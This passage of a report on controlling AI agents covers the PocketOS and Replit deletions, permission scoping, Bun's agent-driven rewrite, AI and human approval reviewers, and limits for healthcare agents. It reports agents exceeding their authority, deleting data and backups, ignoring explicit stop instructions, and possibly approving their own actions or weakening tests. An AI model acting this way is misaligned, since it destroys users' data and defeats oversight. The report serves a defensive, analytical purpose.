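Cases like these suggest what can go wrong, but not how often it does. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million agent tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Nobody knows the number of tasks, and the 188 cases aren't a complete count, since a company that restores its database quietly won't appear on any list. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page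 includes PocketOS based on press reports, and the press noticed the incident because Crane's post attracted millions of views.

In *SNARE* (2026), coding agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. The scenarios were designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary work.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used more routine tasks, and its results depended heavily on the type of work. When agents running GPT-5 had to write a missing function, none deleted a file without being asked. When they had to move or delete files, the rate of unrequested deletions was 24% with one agent framework and 16.5% with another. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, but the difference between tasks still matters. A company that wants to measure its own failure rate should count attempts as well as accidents, separately for each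 kind of task.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

The agent deleted the database despite the safety rules PocketOS had given it. Crane concludes that limits on agents have to be built into the tokens and the infrastructure, because written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

His evidence is weaker than it looks. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed rules it had broken. The most specific was a ban on destructive git commands, which alter the history of the code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The deletion clearly went against the purpose of that rule, but no rule explicitly banned deleting volumes. The agent's answer is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a model can generate a plausible explanation for a mistake whatever caused it.

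Replit's code freeze is better evidence for the argument, as is an example that Crane cites from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The PocketOS case shows a different weakness of instructions, which is that people can only list the dangers they think of. A token that can't delete volumes blocks the deletion even if nobody foresaw why an agent might try it.

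Even a clear instruction against an action only makes an agent less likely to take it, as with the lamp shop's written refund limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies.

Instructions can still help. Qu and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks in which it was easy to do too much. One was to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a production system. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. The researchers then ran matching versions of their scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time without the statement and never with it.

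That is a large benefit from a few sentences, but it isn't a guarantee. The reported significance level implies fewer than 80 matched scenarios, and even 80 scenarios without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3% or 4%. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that tidies folders, but not for one that can delete a company's only database.

Simple permissions can't replace every instruction either. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. It classified 64% of the statements as policies and found that 74% depended on context that nobody could define in advance. "Do not commit until the tests pass" is one such rule, because the same command is forbidden until the tests pass and allowed afterwards. Checking the agent's tool calls isn't enough to enforce it, since the agent may write a script that makes the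 commit and run it later. *ActPlane* therefore puts its checks in the operating system, where they can detect the commit either way. A company without such a system can still keep the rule as an instruction if the worst result of breaking it is having to reverse a commit.

### Better models

These failures may partly reflect the limits of older models, and a more capable agent might have checked which database it was about to delete. Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model in April, and several stronger ones have appeared since. The choice of model matters, as Qu and colleagues found differences of up to 15.9 percentage points between models running in the same framework.

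The framework mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Rates were higher in frameworks that let the agent proceed, including 27.7% in one. A company that upgrades the model but still lets the agent run any command is therefore neglecting the larger factor.

Do and colleagues argue that most of the misbehaviour they found comes from agents misusing their tools, not from a lack of knowledge that a better prompt could supply. They gave agents purpose-built tools and guidelines on common mistakes, which reduced misbehaviour by 52% in one framework and 32% in another. Because they combined the two, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Roughly half or more of the misbehaviour also remained.

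Better models also tend to get more work and wider access. If a new model makes a tenth as many destructive errors per task but the company gives it twenty times as many tasks, the number of accidents doubles. If one task in 100,000 would destroy data worth $1 million that the company can't recover, the expected loss is $10 per task, or $10,000 a month at 1,000 tasks a month. Replacing an account-wide token with a narrow one takes a few minutes and only has to be done once.

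Companies don't let every competent engineer delete the production database, so Amazon's point that a person could have made the same mistake supports restricting agents in the same way. A better model will make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for letting it take recoverable steps without approval, but does much less to justify giving it access to the only copy of something.

### The Bun rewrite

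The strongest case for giving coding agents wide autonomy comes from a project where engineers could test almost everything and undo what they couldn't test. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to convert it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled the project. Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, but his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), gives unusually detailed figures.

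The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The rewrite took 11 days from start to merge and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year and could have done little else in that time.

One engineer, Sumner, supervised up to 64 agents at a time. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read samples of the code and the reviews. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the process instead of correcting each instance by hand.

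None of this would have been enough without Bun's existing tests. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests defined success in detail without relying on the agents' judgement, and each failure gave the agents a specific thing to fix. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version only after checking that every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

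The rewrite passed the tests but introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, a command ran normally in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the release version. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

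The team could fix these because merging the code didn't release it to everyone. Bun first offered the new version as a preview for people willing to report problems. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, adopted it in June, and Willison (2026) found the preview version in his installation. By the time Sumner published his account in July, the team had fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

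About two minutes into the main run, some agents began using git commands that hid or discarded other agents' uncommitted work. Sumner added an instruction forbidding those commands, and the work resumed. A written rule was enough here because breaking it would have wasted only a few minutes of machine time. Some of Bun's tests deliberately exhaust a computer's resources, and Sumner wanted stronger isolation for those than an instruction could provide, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times, which delayed the project but didn't affect anyone using Bun.

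Most business software is harder to hand over to agents in this way. Few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's, and a company building something new has no old program to compare it with. Bun also runs on its users' own computers, so the agents weren't changing a central database of customer records. A rewritten booking system could pass every test and still corrupt live reservations. There is therefore a strong case for giving agents wide autonomy to translate the booking system's code, but a weak case for letting them move its data with the same freedom.

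### Controls on production

An agent that works in staging should have credentials that production rejects. The simplest way to ensure this is to use a separate account for each environment, so that no permission setting in one can grant access to the other. Replit's separation of development and production databases provides part of this protection. The agent's machine must also be free of production credentials left there for other purposes, because an agent with a terminal can usually read any file its user can. The company can scan for them automatically before the agent starts work.

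Short-lived tokens reduce the damage when that search misses something. If a token expires after an hour, a copy left in a file is useless the following week. Railway now offers agents a connection that leaves no token on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool or bypass the connection with an older token it finds elsewhere. Expiry also doesn't prevent errors made while a token is valid, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so short-lived tokens are useful only if their scope is also narrow.

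Delaying the deletion of a database leaves time to reverse a mistake, as does suspending a customer's account before deleting it. Railway had already built this delay into its dashboard, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it by using an older route. The delay therefore has to apply to every deletion route and to the backups, and the agent must not have a separate command that permanently deletes the data before the delay ends.

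Somebody also needs to notice the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that loses a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon may not find out before a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday. Automatically alerting a person whenever a deletion is scheduled would help. Delaying deletions doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces every customer's phone number with a blank, the change goes through as an ordinary update.

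Backups protect against that case if they go back far enough and the agent can't reach them. They should be kept in a separate account, with credentials that let the production system add new copies but not alter or delete old ones. A company that backs up nightly can lose at most a day's work, whereas Crane would have lost three months' work by restoring his newest copy. Companies should regularly practise restoring their backups, because a backup system can fail unnoticed until it is needed, as Mastiff's apparently did. Crane also wants hosting providers to publish how quickly they can recover data, which would have spared him 30 hours of not knowing.

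The last control is to have a separate process put code into production. The agent submits its change, and a deployment program tests it, waits for approval and releases it with a credential the agent never receives. This works only if the agent can't approve its own change or edit the deployment program's rules. Otherwise the agent could add a deletion command to the release script and have the program run it with full production rights. The tests need the same protection, since an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

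Changes that delete data should go through a slower version of this process. If the shop's agent concludes that some delivery records are no longer needed, the first release can stop using them but leave them in place. If nothing has broken after a month, a person can approve a second release that removes them. The shop pays for a little extra storage and can reverse the decision until the records are removed.

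Teams should prepare a few safe actions for emergencies, because a team whose website is down at 3 a.m. will be tempted to ignore these rules and give the agent full access. For example, the agent can restart a service on its own, or restore the previous version of the code if that version still works with the current data. If the repair requires changing the data itself, the agent can write the command and test it on a copy, but an engineer should run it.

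## When human approval stops errors and when it does not

Several of the limits described so far leave the final step to a person. A team leader confirms a large refund, a salesperson approves a pitch, and an engineer runs the command that changes live data. Their approval protects the company only if they notice bad requests and reject them.

The argument for keeping a person in the loop depends on the reviewer seeing what matters, having the time and knowledge to judge it, and being able to refuse without serious consequences. If any of these conditions is missing, approval may add delay without adding much safety. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on healthcare AI, cites research that lists similar conditions for clinicians, whose presence achieves little unless they have knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real chance to intervene.

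### How people use approval prompts

The best figures on human approval come from coding. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked users by default to approve each command or file change before it took effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically.

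Users also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

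Most interruptions have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone watching can stop an agent that spends twenty minutes going in the wrong direction, but nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

### What a 97% acceptance rate means

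A high acceptance rate may mean that the agent's requests are good, but it does not show whether reviewers catch the harmful ones. If 3% of requests are harmful and reviewers reject exactly those, they accept 97% and make no mistakes. Reviewers who reject 3% of requests at random also accept 97%, but they let through about 97% of the harmful ones. A company therefore needs to know how often reviewers reject harmful requests.

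A business can test whether its human approvers catch bad requests by planting some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading the prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

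The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than an engineer whose company's data is at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own AI reviewer. But even a catch rate several times higher would let most of the dangerous commands through.

Other records help show whether requests are approved because the proposals are good or because reviewers are inattentive. A company can check whether reviewers spend longer on risky requests than on routine ones, whether they reject fewer towards the end of a shift, and how often someone later has to reverse an action they approved. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This shows that the same group of users will object when they have a whole proposal to consider, although plans may give them more to disagree with.

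### Automation bias

A reviewer who reads every request may still accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it. This tendency, called automation bias, is best documented in medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known correct one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

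Physicians offered unaltered advice from the model averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

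The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than a clerk approving refunds would get, so time alone isn't enough to prevent errors. Extra time may still make the errors smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. This rate, about 7%, was similar with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

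Experience also helps reviewers catch errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had deliberately built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, and reviewers develop the same trust in a business agent that is usually right.

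AI advice can still make doctors more accurate on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians in dermatology rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI system's answer and sources. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones. Harm can also be rare when the model is rarely wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of those.

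Those results support giving experts AI advice, but relying on experts to catch an AI's errors is a different matter. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI help usually did better than people alone. On average, though, they did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially on decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors working with AI showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone. A person who knows only what the agent knows, and is worse at the task, may therefore overrule it wrongly about as often as rightly. The case for approval is stronger when the person can contribute something the agent lacks, such as a phone call to the customer or knowledge of what the company has promised elsewhere.

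### Evidence that the agent did not choose

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve "removing an unused test volume", but the command would remove the production volume. If the engineer sees only the summary, she can judge only whether it sounds reasonable. The misunderstanding that led to the wrong command may also have made the summary wrong.

Showing the agent's sources helps less than it seems to. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each citation supported the system's answer. When the system was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support. But the system had selected the citations, so checking them wasn't an independent check of the answer.

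Explanations do not reliably help people catch AI errors either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to check, and explanations can sometimes increase their trust in a wrong answer.

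Human approval appears to work better when reviewers have independent information about the AI's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI, three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. One group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It was also told ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the case-by-case warnings.

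Anthropic applied the same idea to its AI reviewer, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. This is meant to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tools' results, the reviewer caught fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The approval screen should therefore show the engineer the exact command, along with facts that ordinary software has fetched from the hosting provider: the volume's name, its environment, when someone last wrote to it and whether a backup exists. The agent's summary can appear below.

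### The approval channel

The approval also has to come from the reviewer. If the agent can write to the place where the system checks for approval, a confused or manipulated agent could approve its own action. If the reviewer confirms with a code that appears in the agent's conversation, the agent could copy it.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions. The approval must travel through a channel outside the agent's working environment, the agent must be unable to read or write to that channel, and the reviewer must prove their identity separately, for instance with a fingerprint or one-time code. Mouzouni checked the published security designs of four major business platforms against these conditions. All four offer some form of human involvement, but none meets all three.

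| Platform | How a person is involved | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Request by Outlook email | The reply returns to the agent's workflow as readable data |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Escalation to a person | Takes place in the conversation the agent is using |
| AWS Bedrock | User confirmation | Returns through the same session as the agent's requests |
| Google Vertex AI | Confirmation before a tool call | The session that requests the confirmation also receives it |

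AWS came closest in one respect, because it can enforce fixed rules outside the agent's code. Those rules allow or forbid an action but don't send it to a person through a separate channel. No platform required reviewers to authenticate separately to approve an action.

The survey dates from April 2026, and Mouzouni was proposing a rival design. The survey compares documents and doesn't demonstrate a forged approval on any of the platforms. It is fairly harmless for the agent to read a plain yes or no answer, since the agent needs it to determine whether to continue. It is much more serious if the agent can write the answer or read a code that grants approval.

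A company can avoid both problems if the system that carries out the action also collects the approval. The shop's payment system could send a request to approve a £180 refund to the team leader's phone, wait for her fingerprint, make the payment and return only the result to the agent.

### The cost of refusing

Approving a request usually takes one click, while refusing it can mean writing a reason, finishing the task by hand and explaining the delay to a customer. Reviewers who are measured on speed therefore have a reason to approve. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in an agent's access so they can get on with their work. According to Anthropic, tiredness with permission prompts was leading engineers at the payroll company Gusto to bypass the checks entirely.

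An agent can also make a request hard to refuse by promising the outcome before asking for approval. If a service agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way and then asks the team leader to approve it, the team leader must either pay or break a promise that may bind the company. The agent should request approval first and tell the customer only that someone is reviewing the refund.

Reviewers can refuse an action more easily if the work can continue afterwards. When Claude Code's AI reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands control back to the user. When a person refuses a request, the agent could similarly propose a smaller refund or pass the case to staff, so the reviewer doesn't have to take over every request she turns down.

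### Prior approval and later review

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward puts less pressure on reviewers, because no customer or engineer is waiting for an answer. Reviewers can also see what happened next and compare cases, so they may notice that twenty small refunds went to one address. If they had approved each refund in advance, they would have seen them one at a time, perhaps over several weeks.

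But if she reviews only a sample, finding a rare problem takes longer than many people expect. If each case has a 10% chance of review, the chance that a bad one escapes is 0.9. The chance of seeing at least one of n bad cases is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With five bad cases, the chance that the company sees at least one is about 41%, so more often than not it will see none. The chance reaches 90% after 22 bad cases, which takes eleven weeks if the agent makes the error twice a week.

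The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad case she sees. If she recognises only half, each bad case has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of five drops to about 23%, and it takes 45 bad cases to reach 90%. Reviewing more cases greatly improves detection. If she reviews half of all cases and recognises every error, the chance of catching at least one of five is 97%. A company can therefore review a large share of cases for the first few weeks after it changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, when new kinds of error are most likely.

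Waiting for 22 errors is acceptable for misfiled notes, £20 refunds or code changes that the team can reverse. By then it is too late if the first error does the damage, as when an agent sends a client's contract to a competitor, deletes the only copy of a database, pays a thief or causes a patient to take the wrong dose. It is also too late once a client has accepted a commitment or the legal deadline for a payment dispute has passed.

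For these harms, the company must either require prior approval or deny the agent permission to act. For the rest, it can use the cost rule from customer service to decide whether approval is worth the reviewer's time, provided it uses a measured catch rate. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, approval would rarely be worth it.

### Review by other agents

An AI reviewer can read every request without getting tired. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. The reviewer has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August.

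The same data suggest that a tired person adds little as a second check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the AI reviewer flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test this.

Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that an 89% catch rate still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review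 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Michael and Roesner add that the commercial agents they tested tend to offer a poor choice between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that users can neither inspect nor control.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can keep a whole project safe by checking one another, a broader job than blocking a single dangerous command. In one task, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. They had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over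 cost.

Teams of agents often made worse choices than a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so using a more capable model did not prevent the problem.

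Srinivasan and colleagues then added review in three forms: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one, because it fell outside their assigned piece. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams showed the same diffusion of responsibility, but it explained much less of the gap.

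The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis results back to the level of a single agent, but only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in the news task. The experiments used only Anthropic's models. A company that adds a reviewing agent to each stage of a process should therefore check that someone or something also tests the final result and can block it.

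### A test for an approval step

An approval step is worth having if it produces few requests and gives the reviewer independent evidence and real power to refuse. Suppose the lamp shop sends all 240 of its daily refunds to its team leader. At two minutes each, they would fill her eight-hour day, and she would soon start approving them without checking. If the agent can issue refunds of up to £100 itself, under a daily cap, she might receive only 15 requests a day and could spend ten minutes on each. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reducing interruptions by combining an agent's requests for more access into a single request to the owner.

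For each of the 15 cases, the order system should show her the delivery record, the customer's photograph of the damage and any earlier refunds to the same card, without the agent selecting or rewording any of it. She should be able to refuse before the agent has promised anything. If she does, the case should go to a colleague, and her performance figures should not be affected.

The shop can then test the step by adding a few false claims each month that the payment system won't pay even if she approves them. If she catches nine out of ten, the shop can use that figure in its cost rule. If she misses most of them, it should fix the step or lower the maximum the agent can refund even with her approval.

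## Healthcare support and the line at diagnosis

The usual proposal for healthcare is to let an agent handle a clinic's paperwork but not diagnose patients. This limit is harder to enforce than a limit on refunds because an agent can give a diagnosis, like a promise to a customer, without making a tool call that another system could reject. Refunds can also wait for human approval, while a patient with a serious symptom may not be able to.

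### Tasks in order of clinical judgement

Clinical judgement is deciding what the facts about a patient's health mean or what to do about them. A support agent's tasks range from ones that need almost no clinical judgement to ones that consist almost entirely of it.

| Task | Example | Clinical judgement needed | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Moving a check-up to Thursday | None, unless the caller mentions a symptom | Acts alone |
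| Reminders | Telling a patient not to eat before a blood test | None, if a clinician wrote the instruction | Acts alone |
| Visit notes | Turning a recorded consultation into a note | A little, in choosing what to leave out | Drafts; the clinician signs |
| Insurance paperwork | Matching a patient's record to an insurer's criteria for a scan | Some, in arguing that the patient meets them | Drafts; staff check the medical claims |
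| General information | Explaining what a potassium test measures | Some, in choosing what is relevant | Answers from approved material |
| Symptom intake | Asking when a pain began and what makes it worse | Considerable, in choosing the next question | Asks and records |
| Urgency sorting | Deciding that a caller needs a nurse now | Considerable | Raises urgency alone, but never lowers it |
| Diagnosis | Concluding that a patient has pneumonia | The most | Drafts for a clinician only |

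This order doesn't match the harm an error can do. A visit note that omits a penicillin allergy may be more dangerous than a poor explanation of a blood test. Even scheduling can involve a hidden judgement, since offering a caller an appointment in three weeks implies that the problem can wait that long.

### What counts as a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a conclusion about which condition a particular person has, based on that person's symptoms, history or test results. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition to specify what Google's medical agent must not tell patients. Ruling out a condition should also count as a diagnosis, because an agent that tells a caller "it doesn't sound like your heart" has reached a conclusion about the caller's heart without naming a disease.

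General information, such as the fact that chest pain can come from a strained muscle, acid reflux or a heart attack, is equally true whoever asks for it. But suppose a 58-year-old smoker describes pain spreading down her left arm, and the agent replies only with a description of heart attacks. Each sentence may be general, but she can infer the agent's conclusion from what it chose to describe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar point in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can direct a patient's actions without using words such as "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this.

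Triage determines how soon a patient needs care and where. A nurse can send someone with crushing chest pain to hospital without knowing whether the cause is a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a panic attack, because she only needs to recognise that it could be dangerous. To tell the same patient that he can wait a few days, she would have to rule out the dangerous causes, which is a large part of diagnosing him.

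An agent can therefore raise the urgency of a case without diagnosing, but it usually can't lower the urgency without doing so. This suggests a workable rule that lets the agent use clinical judgement to notice danger signs, choose its next question and hand the patient over. Under this rule, the agent may not tell a patient which condition she has or doesn't have, or reassure her that a worrying symptom can wait.

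### Chest pain during a booking call

Suppose a man phones to book his annual check-up and mentions that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. The agent should stop booking and tell him, in words the clinic's doctors have approved, that chest tightness can be an emergency and he should call an ambulance now. It should also alert a nurse, who can join the call. It doesn't need to suggest that he is having a heart attack, and it shouldn't offer him an appointment later in the week, even if he insists that he feels fine.

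A fixed list of phrases will catch "chest pain" but miss "it's like someone's sitting on me". A language model will probably recognise the second description, but less predictably. The clinic should let either one trigger the handover. If the list misses 30% of emergencies and the model misses 5%, together they would miss 1.5% if their errors were independent (0.30 × 0.05). The real figure would be higher, because both may miss an unusual description. Once either one triggers the handover, the booking system should refuse to complete the appointment until a nurse clears it, so that the agent can't return to an ordinary booking.

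Unnecessary handovers also cause problems. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering both kinds of error in tools that escalate care. Too little escalation delays treatment, while too much leads to needless care and anxiety, and patients gradually stop trusting the warnings. A clinic can reduce these problems by sending only calls with clear danger signs to the emergency services and doubtful ones straight to a nurse. If 60 calls a month are doubtful and each takes five minutes, the nurse spends five hours a month on them.

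This arrangement depends on a nurse being available. At night, the clinic needs a staffed line for doubtful calls, or the agent has to send those callers to emergency care too. The clinic can test the arrangement by having staff phone in with scripted symptoms and counting how many of the calls reach a person.

### "Is my result normal?"

A patient sees a potassium level of 5.4 on her phone and asks the clinic's agent if that is normal. The lab report gives a normal range of 3.5 to 5.1 and marks her result as high. The agent can tell her this, since it is only repeating the report, and can explain what potassium does. But it makes a diagnosis if it adds that her blood pressure tablets are probably responsible, or that a result so close to the range is nothing to worry about.

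A "normal" test result can mean that the result is within the laboratory's range or that the patient is well. Patients want to know whether they are well, and the range alone isn't enough to tell. Laboratories commonly set a range to include the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it on any given test. A healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the range (1 − 0.95²⁰). A result inside the range can also be a warning. For example, creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, may have doubled since last year and still be within the range.

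The agent should give the patient the laboratory's reference range and flag, tell her who will interpret the result and when, and ask if she has any symptoms on the clinic's list of danger signs. The laboratory system should alert a clinician as soon as a dangerously high result arrives, whether or not the patient has asked about it.

Clinicians can also find this boundary hard to apply. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, an actor played a patient who didn't understand a pathology report describing a "complete mole" after a miscarriage. A nurse practitioner explained that such pregnancies are never viable and can be associated with cancer. The diagnosis was already in the report, so the explanation was arguably general information, but it was also serious news about the patient's own body.

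### The US exemption for decision support

US law draws its line in a different place. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA then has authority over it. Congress exempted some software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, including administrative tools for scheduling and billing. It also exempted clinical decision support, software that informs a clinician who makes the decision, if it meets all four of these criteria:

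1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

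The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Under the third criterion, software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device regardless of its accuracy, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. A tool that lists treatment options for a patient's asthma can therefore qualify for the exemption, but the FDA considers a tool that detects a possible stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician to be a device.

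The January 2026 version relaxed one restriction. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list. This applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The guidance gives examples but no method for judging when that is the case. A single answer also gives the clinician less to compare, and physicians already tend to accept wrong advice from a machine.

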